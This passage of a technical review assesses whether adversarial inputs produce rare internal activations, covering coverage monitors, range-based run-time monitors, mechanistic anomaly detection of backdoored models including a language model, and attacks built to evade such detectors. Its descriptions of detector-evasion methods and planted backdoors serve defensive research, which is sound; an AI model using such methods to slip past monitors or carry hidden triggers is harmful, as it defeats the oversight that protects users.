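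The baselines in that paper also raise doubts. The highest predicted probability had an AUC of only 0.505 for natural errors. Capelli and colleagues found AUCs of 0.87 and 0.90 for it on the harder CIFAR-100, and Ji and colleagues found about 0.9 on CIFAR-10 with the closely related entropy score. Arunan took the natural errors for both training and testing from the validation set, and does not explain how the two were kept apart. If they overlapped, the detector could have memorised some of the errors. These results are therefore weak evidence that abnormal activations accompany natural errors.

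### Detectors trained against attacks in 2026

In 2026, Arash Vashagh and Roozbeh Razavi-Far published two detectors trained directly on attacks, including attacks designed to evade detection. These detectors address practical detection problems more than the question of why adversarial examples work.

A detector fitted to the activations of one network may not work on another. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a detector on one image classifier and adapted it to a replacement. The detector compresses the activations from four stages of the classifier into vectors of 128 numbers each. It treats these vectors as the nodes of a graph, links them by similarity, and learns which nodes and links distinguish PGD examples from natural images. To adapt the detector, they kept the graph part fixed and trained only the parts that convert the new classifier's activations into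 nodes. The old classifier still runs alongside the new one and supplies reference nodes that guide a small correction.

The tests covered three architectural changes on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, a set of photographs with fewer labelled examples. The attacker knew about the detector and tried to evade it while fooling the classifier. The table gives the AUC averaged over datasets, architectural changes and attacks.

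| Detector on the new network | All amounts of new training data | 1% of the new training data |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector without adaptation | 0.299 | 0.299 |
| New detector trained from scratch | 0.840 | 0.789 |
| GraphRectify | 0.877 | 0.764 |

The detector without adaptation used no new data, so its AUC is the same in both columns. Its failure shows that signs of attack in one network's activations do not carry over directly to another's. A successful evasion would also produce an AUC below 0.5, since the attacker was trying to make adversarial images look less suspicious than natural ones. GraphRectify's advantage over a new detector was largest on SVHN (0.938 compared with 0.819).

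These results suggest that relationships between layers can indicate an attack across architectures. They do not show that the same image has rare activations in both networks, because Vashagh and Razavi-Far made new adversarial examples for each new classifier. The detector was also trained on PGD examples, so the relationships it recognises need not be rare.

Their other detector, in *Learning to Verify* (2026), uses activations only during training. For each class, it identifies up to 256 late-layer activations that best distinguish real members of the class from adversarial images labelled as that class. The typical values of these activations in real members form the class's signature. A second network, the verifier, starts as a copy of the classifier. During training, an attack searches for images that fool both networks and have activations close to the signature of the wrong class,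 and the verifier learns to give these images their original labels. In use, the detector rejects an image when the verifier assigns a low probability to the classifier's prediction.

Against attackers who knew about the detector and changed each pixel by at most 8 of the 255 steps, its AUC was between 0.79 and 0.81 on the three datasets. At thresholds that rejected about 5% of natural images, it accepted 51% to 58% of adversarial ones. The signatures mainly improved the verifier's accuracy on unaltered images and did not help the detector detect attacks. Against PGD, its AUC was 0.83 without them and 0.79 with them on CIFAR-10, and 0.86 without them and 0.81 with them on SVHN. Removing the training on attacks reduced the AUC on CIFAR-10 from 0.82 to 0.01.

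The better version of this detector works because a second network, trained on attacks, often disagrees with the first. It does not measure how rare an activation is. Its success does not contradict the correlation claim, but shows that a detector can work without relying on it.

### Applying the procedure to language models

The detectors described so far protect image classifiers. The same procedure could apply to a language model, which represents each word or word fragment of a prompt as a vector in every layer. A detector could store these vectors for ordinary prompts and measure how far a new prompt's vectors are from the stored ones.

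An adversarial prompt is written to obtain an answer that the model should refuse. It often does not fit the definition of an adversarial example, because it need not be a small change to a prompt that the model handled correctly. It may contain a string of meaningless characters or a long fictional scenario, which already makes it a rare input. A large distance in the hidden layers might therefore reflect the prompt's odd wording rather than the model's failure to refuse. Testing harmless prompts with equally odd wording would help to separate the two explanations, as random noise does for images. Testing adversarial prompts that the model correctly refused would show whether unusual hidden states occur only when the model fails to refuse or with adversarial prompts in general.

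## Detection by coverage of training-time behaviour

Density and distance detectors compare a new input's activations with those of training inputs taken together. A simpler method records what each unit did during training, such as whether it was ever on and how high its activation went. Researchers took this idea from software testing. They first used it to judge whether a set of test inputs was thorough enough, and later to check individual inputs while a network is in use.

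### From code coverage to neuron coverage

Code coverage is the share of a program's statements that run during at least one test. A statement that never ran might contain a mistake the tests could not have exposed, so low coverage is a warning. High coverage is weaker evidence, because a statement can work in one test and fail with other values. Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes titled their 2014 study of ordinary programs "Coverage is not strongly correlated with test suite effectiveness".

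*Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* and *TensorFuzz* (2018) both point out that code coverage does not carry over directly to neural networks. A network performs much the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a few inputs can run nearly all of its code, whatever its weights are. Its units' responses, however, differ between inputs. Pei and colleagues therefore introduced neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* (2017), defined as the share of units whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats neuron coverage as the counterpart of statement coverage.

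Pei and colleagues' program, *DeepXplore*, searches for inputs on which several networks that do the same task disagree, since at least one of them must then be wrong. The search also favours inputs that raise neuron coverage, the share of units that respond strongly to at least one input. The 10,000 MNIST test images covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the units in the paper's three digit classifiers.

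The analogy with untested code works best for a ReLU unit that is off for every training input. The training loss then has zero gradient with respect to that unit's weights, so training does not correct them. If an unusual input turns the unit on, its effect on the prediction depends largely on the weights' initial values.

The analogy is weaker for units that have been on. A programmer writes a statement to do a particular job, while a unit contributes to many predictions along with thousands of other units. One input that turned on every unit would give 100% coverage but test the network on only one case.

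Sun and colleagues tried to capture more of the interaction between units. They started from modified condition/decision coverage, a stricter standard for safety-critical software that requires tests to show that each condition can change a decision by itself. One version for networks considers pairs of units in adjacent layers and, according to *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020), measures whether a change of sign in the first unit independently affects the sign of the second.

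### An example with four units

Suppose a layer has four ReLU units, and the training set contains two cats and two dogs.

| Training input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cat | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Second cat | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| First dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Second dog | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 |

With a threshold of zero, the training inputs cover every unit except unit 3, so neuron coverage is 75%.

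In 2018, Lei Ma and colleagues introduced finer measures in a system called DeepGauge. As *TensorFuzz* describes them, k-multisection coverage divides the range of values each unit had in training into k sections and counts the sections that test inputs reach, while boundary coverage counts how often test inputs push a unit above or below its bounds. The four units have eight bounds, but a ReLU never outputs less than zero, so no input can push unit 1 or unit 3 below its minimum. Boundary coverage in this layer therefore cannot exceed 75%. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that computes six such measures for the same network.

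Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed surprise adequacy in 2019. One version uses kernel density. The distance-based version divides one distance by another:

DSA(x) = ‖α(x) − α(xₐ)‖ / ‖α(xₐ) − α(x_b)‖

Here α(x) is the list of activations for x, xₐ is the closest training input to x from the class the network predicts for x, and x_b is the closest training input to xₐ from any other class. The numerator resembles the OC-score but uses activations instead of leaves. The denominator adjusts for how far apart the classes are near xₐ.

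Now suppose that the network labels three new inputs as cats.

| New input | Activations | Newly covered units | Units outside the training range | Units outside the range for cats | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| B | (4, 1, 1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| C | (1, 1, 0, 5) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.83/3 = 0.94 |

Which input ranks as the most unusual depends on the measure. B activates a unit that was never used in training, but its other activations match the first cat exactly, so its DSA is low. C has almost the same activations as the first dog, as an altered photograph of a dog might, and only the two measures that use the predicted class reflect this. A has a value of 4 on unit 1 and 3 on unit 2. Each value occurred in a training cat, but no training cat had both, and a measure computed on each unit separately cannot detect the combination.

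A and C also show why a test set's coverage differs from a score for one input. If the ranges of units 1, 2 and 4 are each divided in half, A and C together reach all six halves. As a test set they have full coverage of those units, although C has a DSA of 0.94. High coverage is good in a test set because it means the tests exercised much of the network, but a single input in use that goes beyond what training covered is a reason for suspicion.

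### Criticism of neuron coverage

In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether test sets with higher coverage find more errors, as they should if errors come from units that earlier tests have not exercised. They added a term to standard attacks that rewarded higher coverage. Higher coverage went with fewer errors found, less natural images and predictions that favoured particular classes. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) had already questioned whether coverage indicates how well a network resists attacks.

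Coverage percentages are also hard to compare between networks, because they depend on more than the test data. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) examines how six coverage measures relate to network depth and to the measures' own settings, using ten networks. For the same network and tests, for example, a higher threshold can lower neuron coverage but never raise it.

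These findings weaken the crudest form of the causal claim, that single unused units mislead the network. They provide less evidence about combinations of units. An adversarial example like A would not increase neuron coverage, so adding many such examples to a test set could expose many errors without raising its coverage.

Rossolini, Biondi and Buttazzo (2021) proposed detectors based on coverage and replied to the critics in *Increasing the Confidence of Deep Neural Networks by Coverage Analysis*. They read Harel-Canada's study, and a 2020 study by Yan and colleagues, as finding a limited relationship between inputs that satisfy coverage criteria and those that popular attacks produce. They argued that this does not apply to their detectors, which compare each new input with a stored record instead of rating a test set. The distinction is fair, because searching for high coverage can be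 a poor way to find errors even if the errors that attackers find do go outside the usual ranges. Rossolini and colleagues also cited their detection rates as proof of a "substantial correlation" with adversarial examples, but these rates are relevant only to the correlation claim, not to the causal one.

### Monitors that store training-time ranges

Traditional run-time verification checks a program against a specification of what it should do. An image classifier has no such specification, so a run-time monitor for a neural network compares the network's behaviour with its behaviour on training inputs. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) stresses this difference.

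A box is a set of ranges, one per unit, that encloses the activations of some training inputs. In the four-unit example, a single box around both cats contains input A. Separate boxes around clusters of similar cats would exclude A, but they would also exclude more of the ordinary cats missing from the training data. The same paper adds boxes for training inputs that the network misclassified, so the monitor can accept an input, reject it or report uncertainty. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a monitor that uses only units whose value before the activation function is always positive, or always negative, for a given class. The monitor stores a bound for each unit and rejects an input when too many units violate their bounds.

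Rossolini and colleagues compared several monitors of this general type on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. Their reference set contained the training images that the network classified correctly with a probability above 0.9. The simplest monitor, single-range coverage, stores each unit's minimum and maximum for each class. For a new input, it counts the number η of units outside the ranges for the predicted class and computes a confidence

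c = 2^(−η/τ)

where τ is a tolerance set separately for each class. The monitor rejects the input if c is below 0.5, which happens when η exceeds τ. In their illustration, τ was 10 and the monitor examined only the first block of layers. A genuine 8 had two units out of range and a confidence of 0.87. An adversarial digit that the network labelled a 6 had 63 units out of range and a confidence of 0.01.

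A tolerance of zero would not work. If a unit's values for n reference images and one new image all come from the same distribution, the chance that the new value falls outside the reference range is at most 2/(n + 1). With about 5,900 reference images per digit, this limit is about 0.03%. The monitor examines about 15,200 units (calculated from the network's layout), so an ordinary digit could have up to about five units out of range on average. As with activation patterns, only the amount of novelty is informative.

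The group also tried a multi-range monitor, which divides each range into sections and adds a penalty when a value falls in a section that few reference images reached. Another monitor used the classes of the 75 nearest reference images in each layer. The table shows the percentage of inputs that two of the monitors rejected, with feature squeezing for comparison. Rejections of safe images are false alarms.

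| Inputs | MNIST, single range | MNIST, neighbours | MNIST, feature squeezing | Fashion, single range | Fashion, neighbours | Fashion, feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 97.1 | 96.0 | 98.9 | 81.3 | 90.7 | 100.0 |
| PGD, smaller changes | 98.9 | 97.0 | 97.6 | 85.2 | 93.5 | 97.3 |
| PGD, larger changes | 100.0 | 95.5 | 88.2 | 97.9 | 85.9 | 32.5 |
| Heavily distorted images | 100.0 | 34.6 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 84.2 | 0.0 |
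| Safe images (false alarms) | 0.9 | 4.5 | 6.2 | 11.0 | 7.9 | 26.8 |

On MNIST, the single-range monitor detected at least 97% of every type of unsafe input in the table, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. On the clothing images, it missed nearly a fifth of the Carlini–Wagner examples and rejected 11% of safe images. The multi-range monitor with 32 sections had false-alarm rates of 4.9% on MNIST and 10.8% on the clothing images, so its finer record did not consistently improve on the single-range monitor.

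False alarms would probably be more common in deployment than in these tests. Rossolini and colleagues counted an image as safe only if the network classified it correctly with a probability above 0.9, which excludes the ambiguous images most likely to have unusual activations. Similarly, they kept only attacks that the network misclassified with a probability above 0.8.

The group used adversarial examples to set the tolerances. This is less of a concern than it was for detectors that learn how to weight layers, because a tolerance only sets how many units may be out of range and cannot make the monitor flag unusually typical activations as a sign of attack. The results therefore support the correlation claim, at least for small networks and for ranges specific to the predicted class.

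The size of the perturbation also seems to matter. On the images of clothes, single-range detection rose from 85.2% to 97.9% when the PGD attack could change each pixel by up to 0.10 instead of 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiments did not include random noise of the same size, which would show how much of this increase comes from distortion alone. On FGSM images of clothes, both range methods did very poorly unless they examined the first of the three monitored layers. As in the ResNet-50 experiment by Jamil and colleagues, the early layers may be reacting mostly to the perturbation's fine texture.

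An attack produced the heavily distorted images by changing reference-like images, often beyond recognition, until the network assigned a chosen label with a probability of at least 0.99. Range monitors detected all of them, but this result may not extend to other unfamiliar inputs, such as natural photographs from a new source. Khaitan and Banerjee found that, in a much larger network, stylised pictures stay close to the connection records of ordinary ones.

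For small networks, ranges take little memory to store and little time to check. The single-range monitor needed about 1.3 MB and increased running time by 23%, while the nearest-neighbour monitor needed over 3 GB and increased it by 1,188%. But Capelli and colleagues note that modern networks easily produce over a million activations. Storing a minimum and a maximum for each of a million units in each of a thousand classes would take two billion numbers.

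Rossolini and colleagues also tested an attack designed with knowledge of the detector. It increases the classification error while reducing the total amount by which activations exceed the stored ranges. When they weighted the second goal as heavily as they could while still producing adversarial examples, single-range detection fell from 98.4% to 74.9% on MNIST and from 96.8% to 87.4% on the clothes. After they reset the tolerances using 800 examples of this attack, detection rose to 92.5% on MNIST and 93.1% on the clothes. False alarms rose to 1.4% on MNIST and stayed at 11.0% on the clothes.

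The recovery may not hold against a better attack. The monitor counts the units that are out of range, but the attack minimised the total amount by which units exceeded their ranges. A hundred units that each exceed their range by a tiny amount add almost nothing to the attack's penalty, but they add a hundred to the monitor's count. An attack designed to reduce the count might leave far fewer units out of range.

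### Mechanistic anomaly detection

All these detectors compare activations. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano and Mark Xu described in 2022, has the broader aim of finding out whether a model produced an output in its usual way. Most experiments use backdoors, which are responses that someone plants in a model during training. A backdoored classifier might label a photograph an aeroplane through its usual computation, because the photograph shows wings, or through a different one, because a small checkerboard in the corner triggers the planted response.

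An unusual computation need not produce unusual activations. Hugo Lyons Keenan, Christopher Leckie and Sarah Erfani, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, therefore examined how predictions depend on the model's weights. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect a trusted set of inputs that the model is known to process normally.
2. Change the model's weights slightly, many times over, keeping them close to their trained values.
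3. After each change, record the loss on every trusted input and on the new input, using the model's original prediction as the label.
4. Measure how closely the new input's losses rise and fall with those of the trusted inputs.

For example, suppose a trusted input has losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 after four changes to the weights. A new input with losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 has a correlation of 1 with it, so the two seem to rely on the same weights. A second new input with losses of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5 has a correlation of 0 with the trusted input. If it is also uncorrelated with all the other trusted inputs, the method treats its prediction as anomalous.

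The theory behind the method approximates the covariance of two inputs' losses as

Cov ≈ gᵀ(βH + γI)⁻¹g′

where g and g′ are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the weights, H describes how sharply the loss on trusted inputs curves as the weights change, and β and γ are constants. The covariance is large when the same weight changes affect both inputs. The group argued that a backdoor has to rely on weight changes that hardly affect trusted inputs, because it would otherwise harm ordinary accuracy and attract attention. In a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, 208 directions of change accounted for 90% of the squared gradient for normal images. For images with the backdoor's trigger, it took 1,605.

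These directions in weight space are analogous to internal states that training seldom produced, in that trusted data do little to constrain the model in either case. But the argument that backdoors must use such directions does not automatically apply to adversarial examples. An adversarial example exploits a weakness that nobody planted, and that weakness may depend on the same weights as correct predictions.

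The backdoor experiments show that a network can perform an unusual computation without producing rare activations. The group trained a language model, Gemma 2-2B, to give a planted answer whenever a user's biography described a software engineer. Mahalanobis distance detected these cases with an AUC of 0.55, close to chance, while correlation with trusted inputs had an AUC of 0.98. In another model, which had been deliberately trained to make the activations for triggered prompts hard to tell from normal ones, Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 0.66 and correlation had an AUC of 1.00. However, that training targeted the Mahalanobis detector, and the group did not test an adversary trying to evade their own method.

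On CIFAR-10, the method detects adversarial examples with AUCs between 0.88 for FGSM and 0.98 for PGD, but the version that achieves this needs all the test inputs at once. It turns the correlations between inputs into distances, maps the inputs into a low-dimensional space, and scores each one by its average distance to the ten nearest trusted inputs. Examples from the same attack may resemble one another and form a cluster, which would make them easier to detect than an adversarial image tested alone.

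This result is more informative than many earlier ones because the method removes direct links between inputs with the same predicted class before mapping them. The OC-score and kernel density instead compare an input only with its predicted class, so they can succeed just because a cat image altered to be classified as a dog still does not resemble a dog. That explanation fits poorly here, and the high AUCs suggest that the network depends on its weights differently for adversarial images than for natural ones.

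The test of adversarial examples was small. It did not compare the method with other detectors or include an attacker who knew about the detector, and the paper does not state how large the perturbations were. On unaltered images from unfamiliar sources, the method had no clear advantage over a nearest-neighbour comparison of activations. For CIFAR-10 and similar-looking datasets, the nearest-neighbour comparison had an AUC of 0.906, compared with 0.865 for the better version of the method. For less similar datasets, the method's best result was slightly higher, at 0.939 against 0.930.

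The method is also slow, taking about 0.12 seconds per image with 2,000 changes to the weights, although roughly 250 changes gave similar results on a backdoor test. The group suggests using it as a second check on inputs that a faster activation monitor has flagged. An adversarial example with ordinary activations would then pass the monitor and never reach the second check.

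## Adversarial examples with ordinary internal states

A detector that looks for rare internal states will miss any adversarial example whose internal state is ordinary. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) showed in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* that such examples exist. They made small changes to photographs so that the network's activations nearly matched those for photographs of something else. Their results predate the detectors described above and are the strongest evidence against the necessity claim.

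### Copying another image's activations

Most attacks try to change the label. Sabour and colleagues targeted a hidden layer instead. They chose a source image, which the altered image had to keep resembling, and a guide image, whose activations it had to copy. If φ(I) is the list of activations that an image I produces in the chosen layer, the attack looks for the image that minimises

‖φ(I) − φ(I_guide)‖², subject to ‖I − I_source‖∞ < δ

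The limit δ is the largest permitted change to any colour value. It was usually 10 of the 255 steps, which left no noticeable distortion. In one example, an altered photograph of a car still looks like the same car, but it produces almost the same activations in the network as a photograph of a dog.

The main experiments used CaffeNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and its last hidden layer, FC7, which has 4,096 units. The group paired 20 source images with guides from all 1,000 classes, giving more than 20,000 pairs. For each pair, they divided the altered image's distance from the guide by the source's distance from the guide, measuring both distances between activations in the chosen layer. A ratio of 0 is a perfect match, and a ratio of 1 means the change brought the image no closer. The table gives the average ratios when the attack targeted FC7 and when it targeted Conv2, an early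 layer.

| Largest change per colour value (of 255) | FC7 | Conv2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| 15 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Although the attack does not use labels, the networks usually gave the altered image the guide's label. In a test of 100 random pairs with a limit of 10 steps, CaffeNet did so 95 times and never gave the altered image the source's label. Other networks gave the guide's label between 97% and 100% of the time.

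### Comparison with natural images

A low ratio does not prove that the activations are ordinary, because the source and guide might be so far apart that 12% of the distance between them still leaves the altered image far from any natural image. Sabour and colleagues compared the altered images with natural images of the guide's class. In FC7, the altered image was often the guide's nearest neighbour, and it was much closer to the guide than other images of the class were to their own nearest neighbours. If the guide was in the reference set, a detector that measured distance to the closest training image of the predicted class, as the OC-score does with leaves, would usually rate such an image as more typical than a genuine member of the class.

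The results were similar when the guide was left out of the comparison. In 71% of CaffeNet pairs, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours, and in 95% they shared at least two. For GoogLeNet, a deeper network, the figures were 87% and 100%.

The group also tested whether the altered image belonged among the guide's neighbours. They fitted a normal distribution around the guide, using 15 of its 20 nearest neighbours, and computed the likelihood of the altered image's activations under it. For comparison, they computed the likelihood for the other five close neighbours and for ten that were farther away.

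In another test, the group measured the angle between the direction from the guide to each of the 15 reference images and the direction from the image under test to the same reference image. They then averaged the cosines of these angles. Suppose the guide is at (0, 0) and two reference images are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). A test image at (0, 0.1) has an average cosine of 0.995, while one at (0, 10) has an average of 0.10, because both reference images lie in nearly the same direction from it.

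By both measures, the altered images produced internal states similar to those of natural images, in FC7 and in an earlier layer with 9,216 units. The results were similar whether the guide images came from the training or the validation set, so memorised training images do not explain them. The group published histograms rather than detection rates, so the results don't show exactly how often a detector would confuse the two kinds of image.

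The attack worked less well on low-resolution images and handwritten characters, where the group often had to allow changes so large that traces of the guide became visible. It also often failed in layer FC7 of a CaffeNet further trained on photographic styles. The evidence is therefore strongest for large networks trained on varied photographs, and weaker for the small digit classifiers on which many detectors did well.

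*Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) also reports activations that resemble those of the wrong class. It measured how far each adversarial image was from real images of the target class in the last convolutional layer, on a scale where a consistent representation averages 1. The great majority of adversarial images scored well below 1, but a low score does not necessarily mean that an image's activations are ordinary. If 1 is the average distance between two real images of the class, and activations are normally distributed in many dimensions, the centre of the class would score about 0.71, although hardly any real image lies near it. Some of these adversarial images may be unusually close to the centre, and a detector that flags only large distances would miss them.

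### Consequences for the three claims

The necessity claim is false for the last hidden layer of CaffeNet, by the measures that Sabour and colleagues used. A weaker version could still hold, in which every adversarial example produces a rare state in at least one layer, or a rare combination of states across layers. Reconstructions of the altered images from early layers looked more like the source, and those from later layers looked more like the guide. Of the units active for the altered image or its source, the share active for both also fell, from 78% in the first convolutional layer to 33% in the fifth and 12% in FC7.

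A natural image seldom produces early-layer activations typical of a car and late-layer activations typical of a dog. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors and MACS check for this kind of disagreement between layers, so they might detect some of these adversarial images. Sabour and colleagues left detection to future work. An attacker could also try to match several layers at once, but judging by the Conv2 figures, early layers seem much harder to match with a small change to the image.

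The same study supports the correlation claim for more conventional attacks. The group made other adversarial images by optimising only for a wrong label, as Szegedy and colleagues did. These images were not close to their nearest neighbours in FC7, and a normal distribution fitted around the nearest neighbour described them poorly. Images from a one-step gradient attack also fitted less well than those that copied a guide. Conventional attacks may produce unusual activations because their objective does not discourage them. Whether the correlation claim holds therefore depends on which attacks researchers include.

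It is harder to judge whether rare states cause adversarial errors. Images that copy a guide's activations cause errors without a rare state in FC7, so rare states there cannot be the only cause, though they could still cause the errors that conventional attacks produce. For the images that copy a guide, the final layer responds much as it should to activations like the guide's. The mistake occurs earlier, when the network produces the activations of a dog from a picture of a car. Rare states in the middle layers could be responsible, but the experiments did not test this.

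Sabour and colleagues also ran the attack on versions of CaffeNet with random weights. With a limit of 10 steps, the average ratio in FC7 was 0.26 for ordinary random weights and 0.12 for orthogonal ones; the trained network's ratio was also 0.12. Small changes to an image could therefore steer its activations towards those of another image even in an untrained network, where training has made no states familiar or unfamiliar. This kind of steering doesn't require gaps in the training data. Such gaps might still matter for errors, but an untrained network can't show this because it hasn't learned to make correct predictions.

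The images also transferred to other networks, which on average misclassified 54% of the images made for one network, though they usually did not assign the guide's label. Lu and colleagues attributed transfer to activation patterns that are unfamiliar in many networks. These images had ordinary late activations in the network they were made for, so transfer does not require unfamiliar late activations in that network. Their activations in the other networks may have been unusual.

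### Informed attackers

Sabour and colleagues did not have to evade a detector, as an informed attacker does. Aldahdooh and colleagues distinguish two kinds of informed attacker. An attacker with limited knowledge knows what kind of detector is in use and which features it examines, but has to estimate the rest. An attacker with perfect knowledge also knows the detector's design, training data and output. Informed attackers have defeated many such detectors on image classifiers, including all ten in a 2017 study by Carlini and Wagner.

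Each defeat applies to a particular detector, so a new detector might still work. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a more general reason to doubt that it would.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr considers a classifier that can reject an input instead of labelling it. The classifier is robust on a natural input x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every other input within ε of x. Rejecting x itself counts as an error, because otherwise a classifier that rejected everything would be perfectly robust.

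Such a detector can be turned into a classifier that never rejects. Given a possibly altered input x̂, the classifier does the following:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts x̂, return its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

Suppose the detector is robust on x at distance ε, and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search must succeed, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may find some other accepted input x′ instead. By the triangle inequality,

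d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So x′ is within ε of x, and its label must be correct because the detector accepts it. The new classifier therefore correctly labels every input within ε/2 of x. For example, a detector that is robust to changes of 8 steps per colour value gives a classifier that is robust to changes of 4 steps.

The argument resembles a result about error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender repeats each bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect one or two flipped bits, because it takes three flips to turn one valid message into the other. But choosing the closest valid message corrects only one flipped bit.

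The classifier may be far too slow to use. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so changing each value by at most 4 steps can produce up to 9³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 2,900 digits. For a neural network, no known method can search them all efficiently. Tramèr's result therefore shows what a robust detector implies but does not offer a practical way to build a classifier.

The reverse also holds. A classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 yields a detector that rejects any input within ε/2 of another input that the classifier labels differently. If this detector accepted an altered input within ε of x and gave it the wrong label, the point halfway between them would have the same wrong label, because it is within ε/2 of the altered input. But that point is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier would not be robust on x. Robust detection and robust classification are therefore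 equally hard, apart from computing time and a factor of two in distance. However, this detector also rejects natural inputs close to the classifier's decision boundary.

### What strong detection results imply

Tramèr used the result to check published detectors. For each one, he estimated the claimed robust accuracy as at least

1 − (false-alarm rate + missed-attack rate + error rate on natural inputs)

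He then compared it with the accuracy of the most robust classifiers he knew of against perturbations half as large. The results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a better classifier than any of these. The table shows four methods described in earlier sections.

| Detector | Data and perturbation size | Robust accuracy implied | Best classifier at half the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST, ℓ2 of 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
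| Kernel density with dropout uncertainty | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, 20 of 255 steps | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, ℓ2 of 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |

Tramèr thinks it much more likely that these results don't hold against every attack of the stated size than that the detectors were an unnoticed breakthrough in robust classification. Most of the 14 papers tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that weren't designed to evade them, but he treated the results as claims about the worst case. His argument doesn't apply to a researcher who claims only to detect the attacks tested, so it doesn't affect the correlation claim.

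The argument would be weaker if a slow classifier could be far more robust than any fast one, because a good detector would then be less surprising. Tramèr knows of no way to gain such robustness by using more computation. Evidence suggests that the amount of training data is the main limit, since adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but does much worse on new ones. Tramèr's construction needs no more data than the detector did.

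Under the necessity claim, every adversarial example within ε has a rarer internal state than almost all natural inputs. If that were true, a threshold on rarity would give a robust detector, and so a classifier robust at ε/2. Anyone who makes the claim for photographs at the usual perturbation sizes is therefore also claiming a large advance in robust classification.

Modest results pass the check easily. The 2026 verifier by Vashagh and Razavi-Far rejected about 5% of natural images and missed at least 51% of informed attacks of 8 steps. From these rates, the formula gives an accuracy of at most 44%, even before subtracting the classifier's own errors. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached about 79% against changes of 4 steps, so the verifier's results do not imply an unusually robust classifier. The check does not work on an AUC alone, because the formula needs error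 rates at a particular threshold.

The proof also applies to tree ensembles, but its practical implications differ. Kantchelian's exact method can express problems like the search for an accepted input near x̂, so the classifier might be usable for a small ensemble. On the covtype data, a rarity detector for XGBoost that was robust at 0.028 would imply a classifier robust at 0.014, the median size of the smallest change that defeats XGBoost. GROOT's robust tree ensembles already resist much larger changes, so this classifier would be valuable mainly if it kept XGBoost's higher accuracy.

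### Making attacks costlier

Defenders can reply that a detector need not stop every attack to be useful. Requiring an ordinary internal state leaves the attacker fewer inputs to choose from, so the smallest successful perturbation can only stay the same or grow. If it grows enough, the altered input becomes easy to notice, or the attack becomes impractical.

Certified defences come with a proof that no attack of a given size succeeds. On CIFAR-10, a certified detector, which can reject inputs, had a robust accuracy of 37% against changes of 8 steps, while a certified classifier had 39% against changes of 4 steps. The detector had 32% against changes of 16 steps, and the classifier had 33% against changes of 8 steps. Tramèr takes these results as support for the factor of two. They concern rejection in general, however, and don't show that rarity is a good reason to reject.

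The evidence that adversarial examples produce rare internal states in networks is less direct. SafetyNet reduced the success of the informed attacks that its designers tried, and the single-range monitor still caught about three quarters of the MNIST examples designed to evade it, but a better attack might have succeeded more often in either case. In the figures from Sabour and colleagues, halving the limit on pixel changes from 10 steps to 5 raised the average ratio in FC7 from 0.12 to 0.32, so a closer match required a larger change to the image. But the change at 10 steps was still invisible to a person, so on large photographs this requirement gives little protection if the detector examines only that layer.

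Another input's internal state is harder to copy in a tree ensemble than in a neural network. Two very different images can produce nearly the same activations in a network, but two inputs reach the same leaves in a tree ensemble only if they lie in the same box. Moving an input into that box can take a much larger change, as in the five-tree example.

Zhang and colleagues' comparison of attacks gives rough limits on how large a perturbation must be to fool the model and evade a detector. The lower limit, for any detector, is the smallest perturbation that fools the model. The upper limit, for an OC-score detector, is the perturbation that reaches a box containing a training input of another class, because its OC-score can be 0. An OC-score detector could therefore increase the average perturbation needed by at most 11% on breast-cancer, but by a factor of up to about 60 on webspam. The true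 increase is probably smaller, because a usable threshold lies above 0, so the attacker doesn't have to reach such a box.

Nobody has yet measured where an informed attack on trees would fall between these limits. Devos and colleagues (2022) claim only that their method makes attacks more difficult, and acknowledge that it may inspire new ones.

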